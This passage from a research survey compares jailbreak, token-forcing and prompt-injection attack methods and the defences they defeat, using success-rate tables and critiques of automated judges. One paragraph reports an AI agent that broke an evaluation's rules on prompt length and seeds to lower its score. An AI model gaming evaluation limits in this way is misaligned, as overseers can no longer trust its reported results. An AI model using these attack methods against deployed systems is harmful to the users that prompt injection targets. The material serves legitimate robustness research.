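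Tuning also explains much of the apparent progress since 2023. The original GCG with tuned settings averaged 3.26, almost the same as the best of its successors with default settings. A new method that beats untuned GCG may therefore just have better settings. The tuned settings did not always carry over to other models. Panfilov and colleagues tuned on Qwen, where the strongest method improved greatly, but it did not improve on Gemma 7B and got worse on Llama 3 8B.

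Claude's method had the best average by a wide margin, but it did worse than untuned GCG on Llama 2 7B, which is surprising because the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. A comparison on Qwen alone would have greatly exaggerated how well the improvement generalizes.

### Recombining and tuning known methods

In each round, the agent read the code and results of the earlier methods, wrote a new one, tested it on five random targets, and used the result to plan the next. Its sixth method combined the dense-to-sparse relaxation with LSGM's gradient scaling, and already did better than any automatically tuned method. A later version also added up the loss over parallel searches in a different way. The agent then tried 46 variants that differed only in their settings, and the best of these is the method in the table.

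The combination mattered as well as the tuning. Automatically tuning the dense-to-sparse method alone lowered its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24, while the agent reached 0.26. A second agent, using the model Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination and reached a test loss of 0.24. Few of the agents' ideas were new, and the new ones were mostly ways to escape a local minimum, such as replacing a few tokens at random when a search had stopped improving.

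The agents also relied heavily on earlier research. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all the earlier methods. The automatic tuner had 100 trials for each of 25 methods but could change only their settings. It also overfitted, lowering the strongest method's loss to 1.70 on the training targets but only to 2.45 on new ones. The $10^{17}$ operations cover only the final search, which is reasonable for a method that people will use many times, but they leave out the work of developing and tuning it.

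In separate experiments on models with safety training, agent-designed methods also outperformed the earlier ones. In one of those runs, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began breaking the comparison's rules. It lengthened the prompt beyond the limit, tried many random seeds, and started each search from the best prompt of the last one. The training loss fell sharply, but results on new test cases did not improve. Evaluations need to enforce their limits on prompt length and computation, since a program that optimises the score may find ways around them.

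### Gradient-free search in two rankings

The methods without gradients did poorly at forcing a model to output random tokens. The best of them, a genetic algorithm, came 22nd of 33 entries, with an average loss of 10.5. PRS, which swaps tokens at random and keeps a swap if the loss falls, came 27th with 12.3. BEAST was 29th, and an adapted version of Best-of-N was 30th. Uniform guessing would give an average loss of about 12, so these searches made little progress within this budget.

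PRS came first by a large margin when Boreiko and colleagues compared five methods for getting models to comply with requests they should refuse. A judge decided whether each response complied. The comparison covered 300 requests and ten models, all given the same safety instructions. The researchers also required every prompt to look roughly like ordinary text, so that methods producing nonsense faced the same restriction as methods producing sentences.

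To measure this, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token $w_n$ after token $w_{n-1}$ is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first token,

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

with 1 added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of eight tokens in a row is the geometric mean of $1/P$ over their seven pairs. If each pair has a probability of one in 100, the perplexity is 100, and if each has one in a million, it is a million. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary passages would pass. Unlike a perplexity computed by the target model, this measure is the same for every model, and a reader can see which pairs are responsible for a high value.

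The limit stopped nearly all the prompts that unmodified GCG and PRS produced. But when the researchers restricted each method to prompts within the limit, the success rates fell only slightly. The table gives averages over the ten models, in percent.

| Method | Way of searching | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token swaps inside a ready-made template | 89 | 82 |
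| GCG | Token swaps shortlisted by gradient | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search over readable text | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Beam search | 10 | 10 |

PRS won because of differences in setup, not because random swaps are better than gradients. It had a template, which GCG lacked, and it only needed to make one opening token likely, whereas GCG aimed for a longer opening. The judge also checked prompts from up to ten points in a PRS search, which may have given it more chances to succeed. When Panfilov and colleagues removed the template and required ten exact tokens, PRS fell to 27th. Measuring what the gradient contributes would require giving GCG and PRS the same template, target and number of attempts.

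The text-space methods' low scores also depend on the model that writes the prompts. PAIR and AutoDAN used Mixtral 8x7B, which is now an old model. AutoDAN still did better than GCG on four of the ten models, though by only 1 or 2 points on two of them.

When Boreiko and colleagues instead limited the perplexity that Llama 2 7B itself assigned to the prompt, PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, the same rate as with the word-pair limit, but the median search took 4.5 times as much computation. With a smaller budget, the perplexity limit would have wrongly appeared to give stronger protection.

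Boreiko and colleagues also checked the judges against 2,000 responses that two of them had labelled by hand. The HarmBench judge matched the human labels on 92% of responses, counting 4% of failures as successes and missing 18% of successes. A judge that used Llama 3 70B matched on 91%, but counted 10% of failures as successes and missed only 6% of successes. If a method truly succeeded on 30% of requests, its measured success rate would be 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 27% with the first judge and 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35% with the second. A gap of 8 points between two papers could come entirely from the judge. The error rates also vary with the kind of response. Some methods scored 0% to 2% on some models with the HarmBench judge, which would be very unlikely if it counted 4% of every method's failures as successes.

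### Activating internal features

A comparison of methods for activating a model's internal features needs no such judge, because the program can measure the activation directly. Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts by beam search and then improves them, choosing at each step between token swaps shortlisted using gradients and swaps to which the model assigns high probability. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on one solution. The other methods were GCG, BEAST and EPO, an extension of GCG that maintains a range of prompts from fluent to strongly activating.

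ADAPT found a stronger activation than GCG on 70% of features, than EPO on 79%, and than BEAST on 84%. GCG beat BEAST on 56% of features and was better in the early layers, but BEAST was slightly better in the last ones. GCG and BEAST tend to fail on different features, so combining them plausibly explains ADAPT's success, as with the combined methods that Claude devised.

Cardoso and colleagues gave each method roughly the same amount of computation, about 80 seconds per search on one type of graphics card, and most prompts were around ten tokens long. Tuning was less even, because they used standard settings for the older methods but designed ADAPT after studying how GCG fails on features of this kind. EPO had a further disadvantage because it also optimizes for fluency, while the comparison measured only activation.

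The prompts are meant to show people what a feature represents, and stronger activation also seems to help with this. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features revealed the pattern. The correlation between activation and rating was 0.65 for GCG. ADAPT's prompts received the highest ratings.

### When the score misses the goal

In image generation, the search method with the best score can be worse at the actual task. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* compared ways to reconstruct the prompt behind a generated picture. Generating new pictures for every candidate prompt would take too long, so the searches maximised a substitute score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The researchers started with 100 prompts and ten pictures generated from each, then generated new pictures from the recovered prompts and compared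 them with the originals.

GCG was among the best methods at raising the CLIP score. All the token searches found prompts that scored higher than the original ones, a clear sign that a higher score did not always mean a closer match to the picture. The prompts that reproduced the pictures best came from two methods with low CLIP scores. One was a loop in which GPT-4o mini proposed prompts, looked at the resulting pictures and revised the prompts. The other was a captioning program that described each picture once, without any search.

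The revision loop scored 262 on a standard measure of the difference between sets of images, where lower is better. The captioner scored 270, and PEZ, the best token search on this measure, scored 280. New images from the original prompts scored 210. GCG did worse than PEZ and about the same as random token swaps. Both GCG and the random search came close to their best result within 25 of the 3,000 steps, so the gradient made almost no difference.

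PEZ also needed far less computation, because each of its steps takes one forward and one backward pass, while GCG and the random search evaluated 512 candidates per step. Yet PEZ is one of the weakest methods for forcing a model to produce exact tokens. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* does not settle why, but suggests that differences in the models or the shape of the loss may be responsible. Matching a picture is also a less strict goal than producing an exact string, where every token must be right, because many different prompts can match a picture reasonably well.

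Only the revision loop had access to generated pictures, so the result does not show that token search is worse in general. But a better optimiser would not have helped much here, because the token searches had already found prompts with a higher substitute score than the true prompt.

### Rewarding the meaning of a response

Most jailbreak searches only try to force a fixed opening phrase of agreement, and the model may still not comply after producing it. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a case where GCG made the chosen opening more than 60% likely on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then continued harmlessly. Boreiko and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an earlier Gemma model, which often refused immediately after the target token.

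Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with the expected reward

$$J(x) = \mathrm{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where $y$ is a response that the model might give to prompt $x$ and $R(y)$ is a judge's score for its meaning, between 0 and 1. Any response with the desired meaning counts, however it begins. The program can't differentiate through the random choice of a response, so it uses REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. It collects $K$ responses and estimates the gradient as

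$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right)\nabla_x \log p(y_i \mid x).$$

This formula resembles the one Gao and colleagues used to train a model that writes prompts, except that each response's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses. For example, if the goal is a response about the sea and three responses get rewards of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The gradient here is taken with respect to the prompt's tokens, so the searcher needs white-box access.

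Few random responses succeed at first, so using them alone would give the search almost no guidance. The method therefore uses up to four responses: the old fixed opening, the greedy response, a random one, and the most likely successful response found so far.

The table shows results, in percent, on 200 HarmBench requests for GCG and for the projected gradient descent method that Geisler and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Within each method, the other settings were essentially the same.

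| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | Projected descent, fixed opening | Projected descent, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

On Llama 3 8B, projected gradient descent leads GCG by 22 points with the fixed opening. With the new objective, it trails by 4 points, a gap small enough to be chance. The 22-point lead came largely from how each method interacted with a poor objective, and anyone who compared them only with the fixed opening would have wrongly concluded that projected gradient descent searches much better on this model.

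Geisler and colleagues also separated the two uses of GCG's loss, shortlisting swaps and choosing among them, and found that the objective used to choose mattered more than the method of shortlisting. On 50 requests with Llama 3 8B, drawing swaps at random and using the new objective only to choose the best candidate did much better than standard GCG, which uses a gradient but optimizes for the fixed opening. When the selection objective was the same, gradient shortlists still beat random ones, so the gradient is somewhat informative. But even shortlists from the old fixed-opening gradient worked well when the final choice was based on the new objective.

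The new objective takes more computation per step because the model must generate responses and the judge must score them. Even so, on Llama 3 8B it did better than standard GCG at most running times, including when standard GCG had ten times its usual number of steps. More seriously, GCG's search with the new objective optimised the score of the same HarmBench judge that later graded the results, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's errors. With projected gradient descent, a different judge guided the search, and success rates still rose by 5 to 30 points.

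The REINFORCE objective loses its advantage when the goal is an exact text. Panfilov and colleagues replaced the judge with the share of target tokens that the response matched, and GCG with the REINFORCE objective came 31st of 33 in their comparison. The target was ten random tokens, and almost no response matches any of them by chance. The reward therefore presumably stayed near zero and gave the search little indication of which prompt changes helped, while the ordinary token-forcing loss could fall gradually from the start.

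## Tests against defended systems, with human attackers

Companies that deploy language models often add defences, and attackers can change their approach once they learn what those defences stop. Testers can account for this by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Some tests also recruit people to write attacks by hand, which is called human red-teaming.

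Many of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that a model reads while working as an agent for a user. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

### Attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these had success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. They used search on eight, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting earlier attempts based on the target's responses and a critic model's scores. They used reinforcement learning on four to train a model that writes attacks, and a gradient-based method, GCG, on only one.

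| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt by its source | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
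| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a hidden key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
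| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. The results for the search come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and messaging tasks in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo's own fixed attack had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 5% of cases. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it.

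The success rate also depended on the underlying model. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without any defence and in 47% to 81% with one. PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but it reduced the share of AgentDojo's normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

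Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent settle on a plan before it reads untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the attacks would certainly have failed against these defences, because the injected text can't change the plan. Such defences suit only some tasks, but the 12 results don't show that they are weak.

### People against automated search

The study also included a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of these within 800 queries, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

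This comparison is between a crowd of people and a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it would probably have raised its score. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

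The competition's success rates per submission are a poor measure of the defences. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is unlikely to have made attacks easier. The two challenges may instead have attracted different people, or participants may have reused an attack that worked.

### The advice to prefer text-space methods

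Nasr and colleagues generally recommend text-space methods over gradient-based ones. Their own experiments offer little direct support for this, because they tried both on only one defence, RPO, where the gradient-based method reached 96% and reinforcement learning 98%. Their main reasons are that small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects, that gradient-based attacks are slow and need extensive tuning, and that skilled people regularly outperform automated attacks. Human attackers' success shows that readable text can work very well, but it doesn't show which automated method finds such text best.

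Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, running GCG and TAP on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. TAP is a text-space method in which a language model proposes several variations of an attack, a judge scores them, and the search continues from the best. Against Qwen3 4B, attacks tailored to a single task succeeded in 44.6% of cases with TAP and 23.0% with GCG. For universal attacks, which have to work on many tasks, the rates were 45.2% and 24.1%.

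TAP's advantage depended on the model that wrote the attacks. With GPT-5 Mini in place of GPT-5, TAP's universal attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases, less than half of GCG's rate, although its single-task attacks still did better than GCG's. GCG was also optimized for an indirect goal, making the agent announce the unwanted action, while AgentDojo counted only the action itself.

Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random token swaps on two of the four groups of tasks. The random version succeeded in about 33% of cases and the original in about 25%, so the gradient didn't visibly help there. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG, but TAP's time doesn't reflect how much computation GPT-5 used.

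Other results suggest that gradient-based methods could be improved. The best earlier method in *Claudini* reached a success rate of 82% against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign after automatic tuning, and a method designed by an AI agent reached 100%. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) adapted a gradient-based attack to the way models distribute attention. The adapted attack succeeded in 20% of 40 cases against a Llama 3 model with the related defence SecAlign, more than plain GCG did, and allowing five more tokens raised the rate to 57.5%.

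Whether gradient-based attacks take too much computing time also depends on the purpose. *SecPO* (2026) estimates that the fastest ones take about one minute per example on one graphics processor. At that rate, a test with 100 examples would take less than two hours, which is practical. Attacking 100,000 examples to train a model would take about 1,700 hours, and *SecPO* describes gradient-based attacks as too slow for this.

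Text-space methods are therefore a sensible first choice for a tester who has a capable attacking model and sees only the target's responses. For a tester with access to the target's weights, the evidence supports trying both text-space methods and methods that use the weights.

### Different success rates for the same defence

Attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign range from 11% to 100% in the tests listed below. *PISmith* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 13 benchmarks, using a reinforcement learning method called RL-Hammer and three search methods, including TAP and PAIR.

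| Test | Model size | Attacker's goal | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 70 billion | Make an agent take an action | Search, up to 800 queries | 96% |
| *Claudini* | 70 billion | Make the model output one word | Best earlier method, tuned | 82% |
| *Claudini* | 70 billion | Make the model output one word | Method designed by an AI agent | 100% |
| *PISmith* | 8 billion | Varies across 13 benchmarks | Three search methods, first attempt | 11–21% |
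| *PISmith* | 8 billion | Varies across 13 benchmarks | RL-Hammer, first attempt | 48% |

The 100% and 96% do not show that gradients work better than search, because outputting one word is a different task from calling a tool with the right details. The 96% and 11–21% do not show that the larger model is less secure, because the tests also used different benchmarks, attacking models and numbers of attempts. RL-Hammer's success rate rose from 48% with one attempt to 70% with ten.

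PIGuard's results vary in the same way. The best attack in *AutoDojo* (2026) succeeded against it in 28.0% of cases, compared with 71% in Nasr and colleagues' test. But *AutoDojo* limited every attack to a budget equal to six rounds of its own search, and its best attack reached only 52.4% even without a defence. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they also gave the attacker the detector's confidence scores. The lower rate is therefore due more to the test than to PIGuard. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same tasks and model, with the same feedback and budget.

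### Exploited scores and unreliable judges

When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. AgentDojo's programmatic check is harder to exploit than a judge's opinion, but it also made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals in the competition.

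Hofer and colleagues compared TAP's judge, GPT-5 Mini, with AgentDojo's check. The judge identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful against Qwen3 4B had worked. These false positives can inflate the measured success rate and end the search before it finds a working attack, because TAP stops once the judge's score is high enough.

With GPT-5 as the target, the judge was right 85.9% of the time, but only 29.4% of the successes it reported were real. These figures imply that, out of 1,000 attacks, about 59 succeeded and the judge wrongly counted another 141. A report based on the judge alone would have put the success rate at 20% instead of 6%. The judge's accuracy was high mostly because many of the attacks were obvious failures.

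*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than guessing. The HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Boreiko and colleagues had found that the same judge agreed with people on 92% of responses.

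Part of the gap arises because the researchers had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. The result shows that judges are bad at catching each other's false alarms, but not that they misjudge half of all responses.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were harmful.

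A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) counted an attack on Anthropic's models as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This should remove many isolated errors. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for some kinds of requests, its judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong.

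### Small edits to an optimised string

Prompt sensitivity can also work against an attacker. *SmoothLLM* (2023) took strings that GCG had found and changed 10% of their characters. When it inserted random characters or altered one continuous stretch, the attack's success rate fell below 1%. GCG had optimised an exact sequence of tokens, and these edits break up that sequence.

The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly edits each one and combines the model's responses. If an adversarial string still works on an edited copy 20% of the time and the defence follows the majority of ten copies, the attack needs at least six successes, which would happen in only 0.6% of cases. But the edits also damage ordinary prompts, and typos lower the accuracy of current models.

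A fixed GCG string is a weak test of such a defence, since an attacker who knows about the edits can look for text that survives them. A readable sentence, for example, often keeps its meaning despite a few typos. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which describes a newer defence of this kind, uses the text-space method PAIR for its adaptive test because gradients can't pass through the defence. A defence that blocks gradients can therefore look strong against GCG even if other searches would break it.

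Adaptive versions of GCG are still useful when the attacker can compute gradients. In *LocalAlign* (2026), one such version quickly brought the loss close to zero on an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. On a model trained with the paper's own method, the loss ended higher than it had started on Meta-SecAlign. This could mean the model is more robust, or that this search works badly on it.

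### Attacks that work on other models

An attacker without access to a model's weights could optimise a string on an open model and try it on the target, but optimised text transfers less reliably than the altered images of Szegedy and colleagues. Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on seven other models. The strings for single tasks succeeded in 61.3% of cases on the original model, 24.7% on Qwen3 32B and 24.4% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They succeeded in less than 2% of cases on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Universal strings did better than single-task strings on Gemini, succeeding in 7.7% of cases.

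*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what predicts transfer. Researchers can identify a "refusal direction" in a model's hidden states, which is associated with refusing a request. Suffixes were more likely to transfer if they moved the hidden state further away from refusal, and less likely if the request itself was closely aligned with the refusal direction. Rewording requests changed transfer as these correlations predicted, which is stronger evidence than the correlations alone.

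Attacks written by people transfer more widely, especially attacks that have worked on a resistant model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5.

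The two studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't prove that readable text transfers better than optimised strings. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, so some of the attacks had in effect been selected for transfer. Many attacks failed even when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, so a single success is weak evidence that an attack is reliable.

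### A larger public competition

The competition that supplied these attacks ran in late 2025 with 464 participants and 13 models. An attack had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of this in its final response to the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

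The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per attempt includes failed attempts by beginners and failed early drafts, while the rate per scenario depends on how long people kept trying. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition ended.

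Robustness depended more on the model family than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues consider their figures an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Most models also ran without extended reasoning. Gray Swan, the company that runs the competition, held it again several times through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

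### Automated attackers and newer models in 2026

People no longer have a general lead over automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks while other models trained to resist them. On scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attacks on GPT-5.1 without being able to query it. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, succeeded far more often than people had. It is a text-space method, but training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

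OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model in less than 4% of attempts, and none of the old human-written attacks really worked when the researchers reran them. These are clear improvements over earlier models. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, and nobody had adapted the human-written attacks to the new model. New attacks by people or by a separately trained model would be a stronger test.

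The success rate of attacks can vary greatly with the number of attempts and the kind of software the model is using. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

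If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would reach 98% after 20 attempts. The actual rate was still well below that after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of repeated sampling.

Claude Opus 5 did better. The Decoder, citing the model's system card, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can keep trying and choose the weakest scenario may succeed more often.
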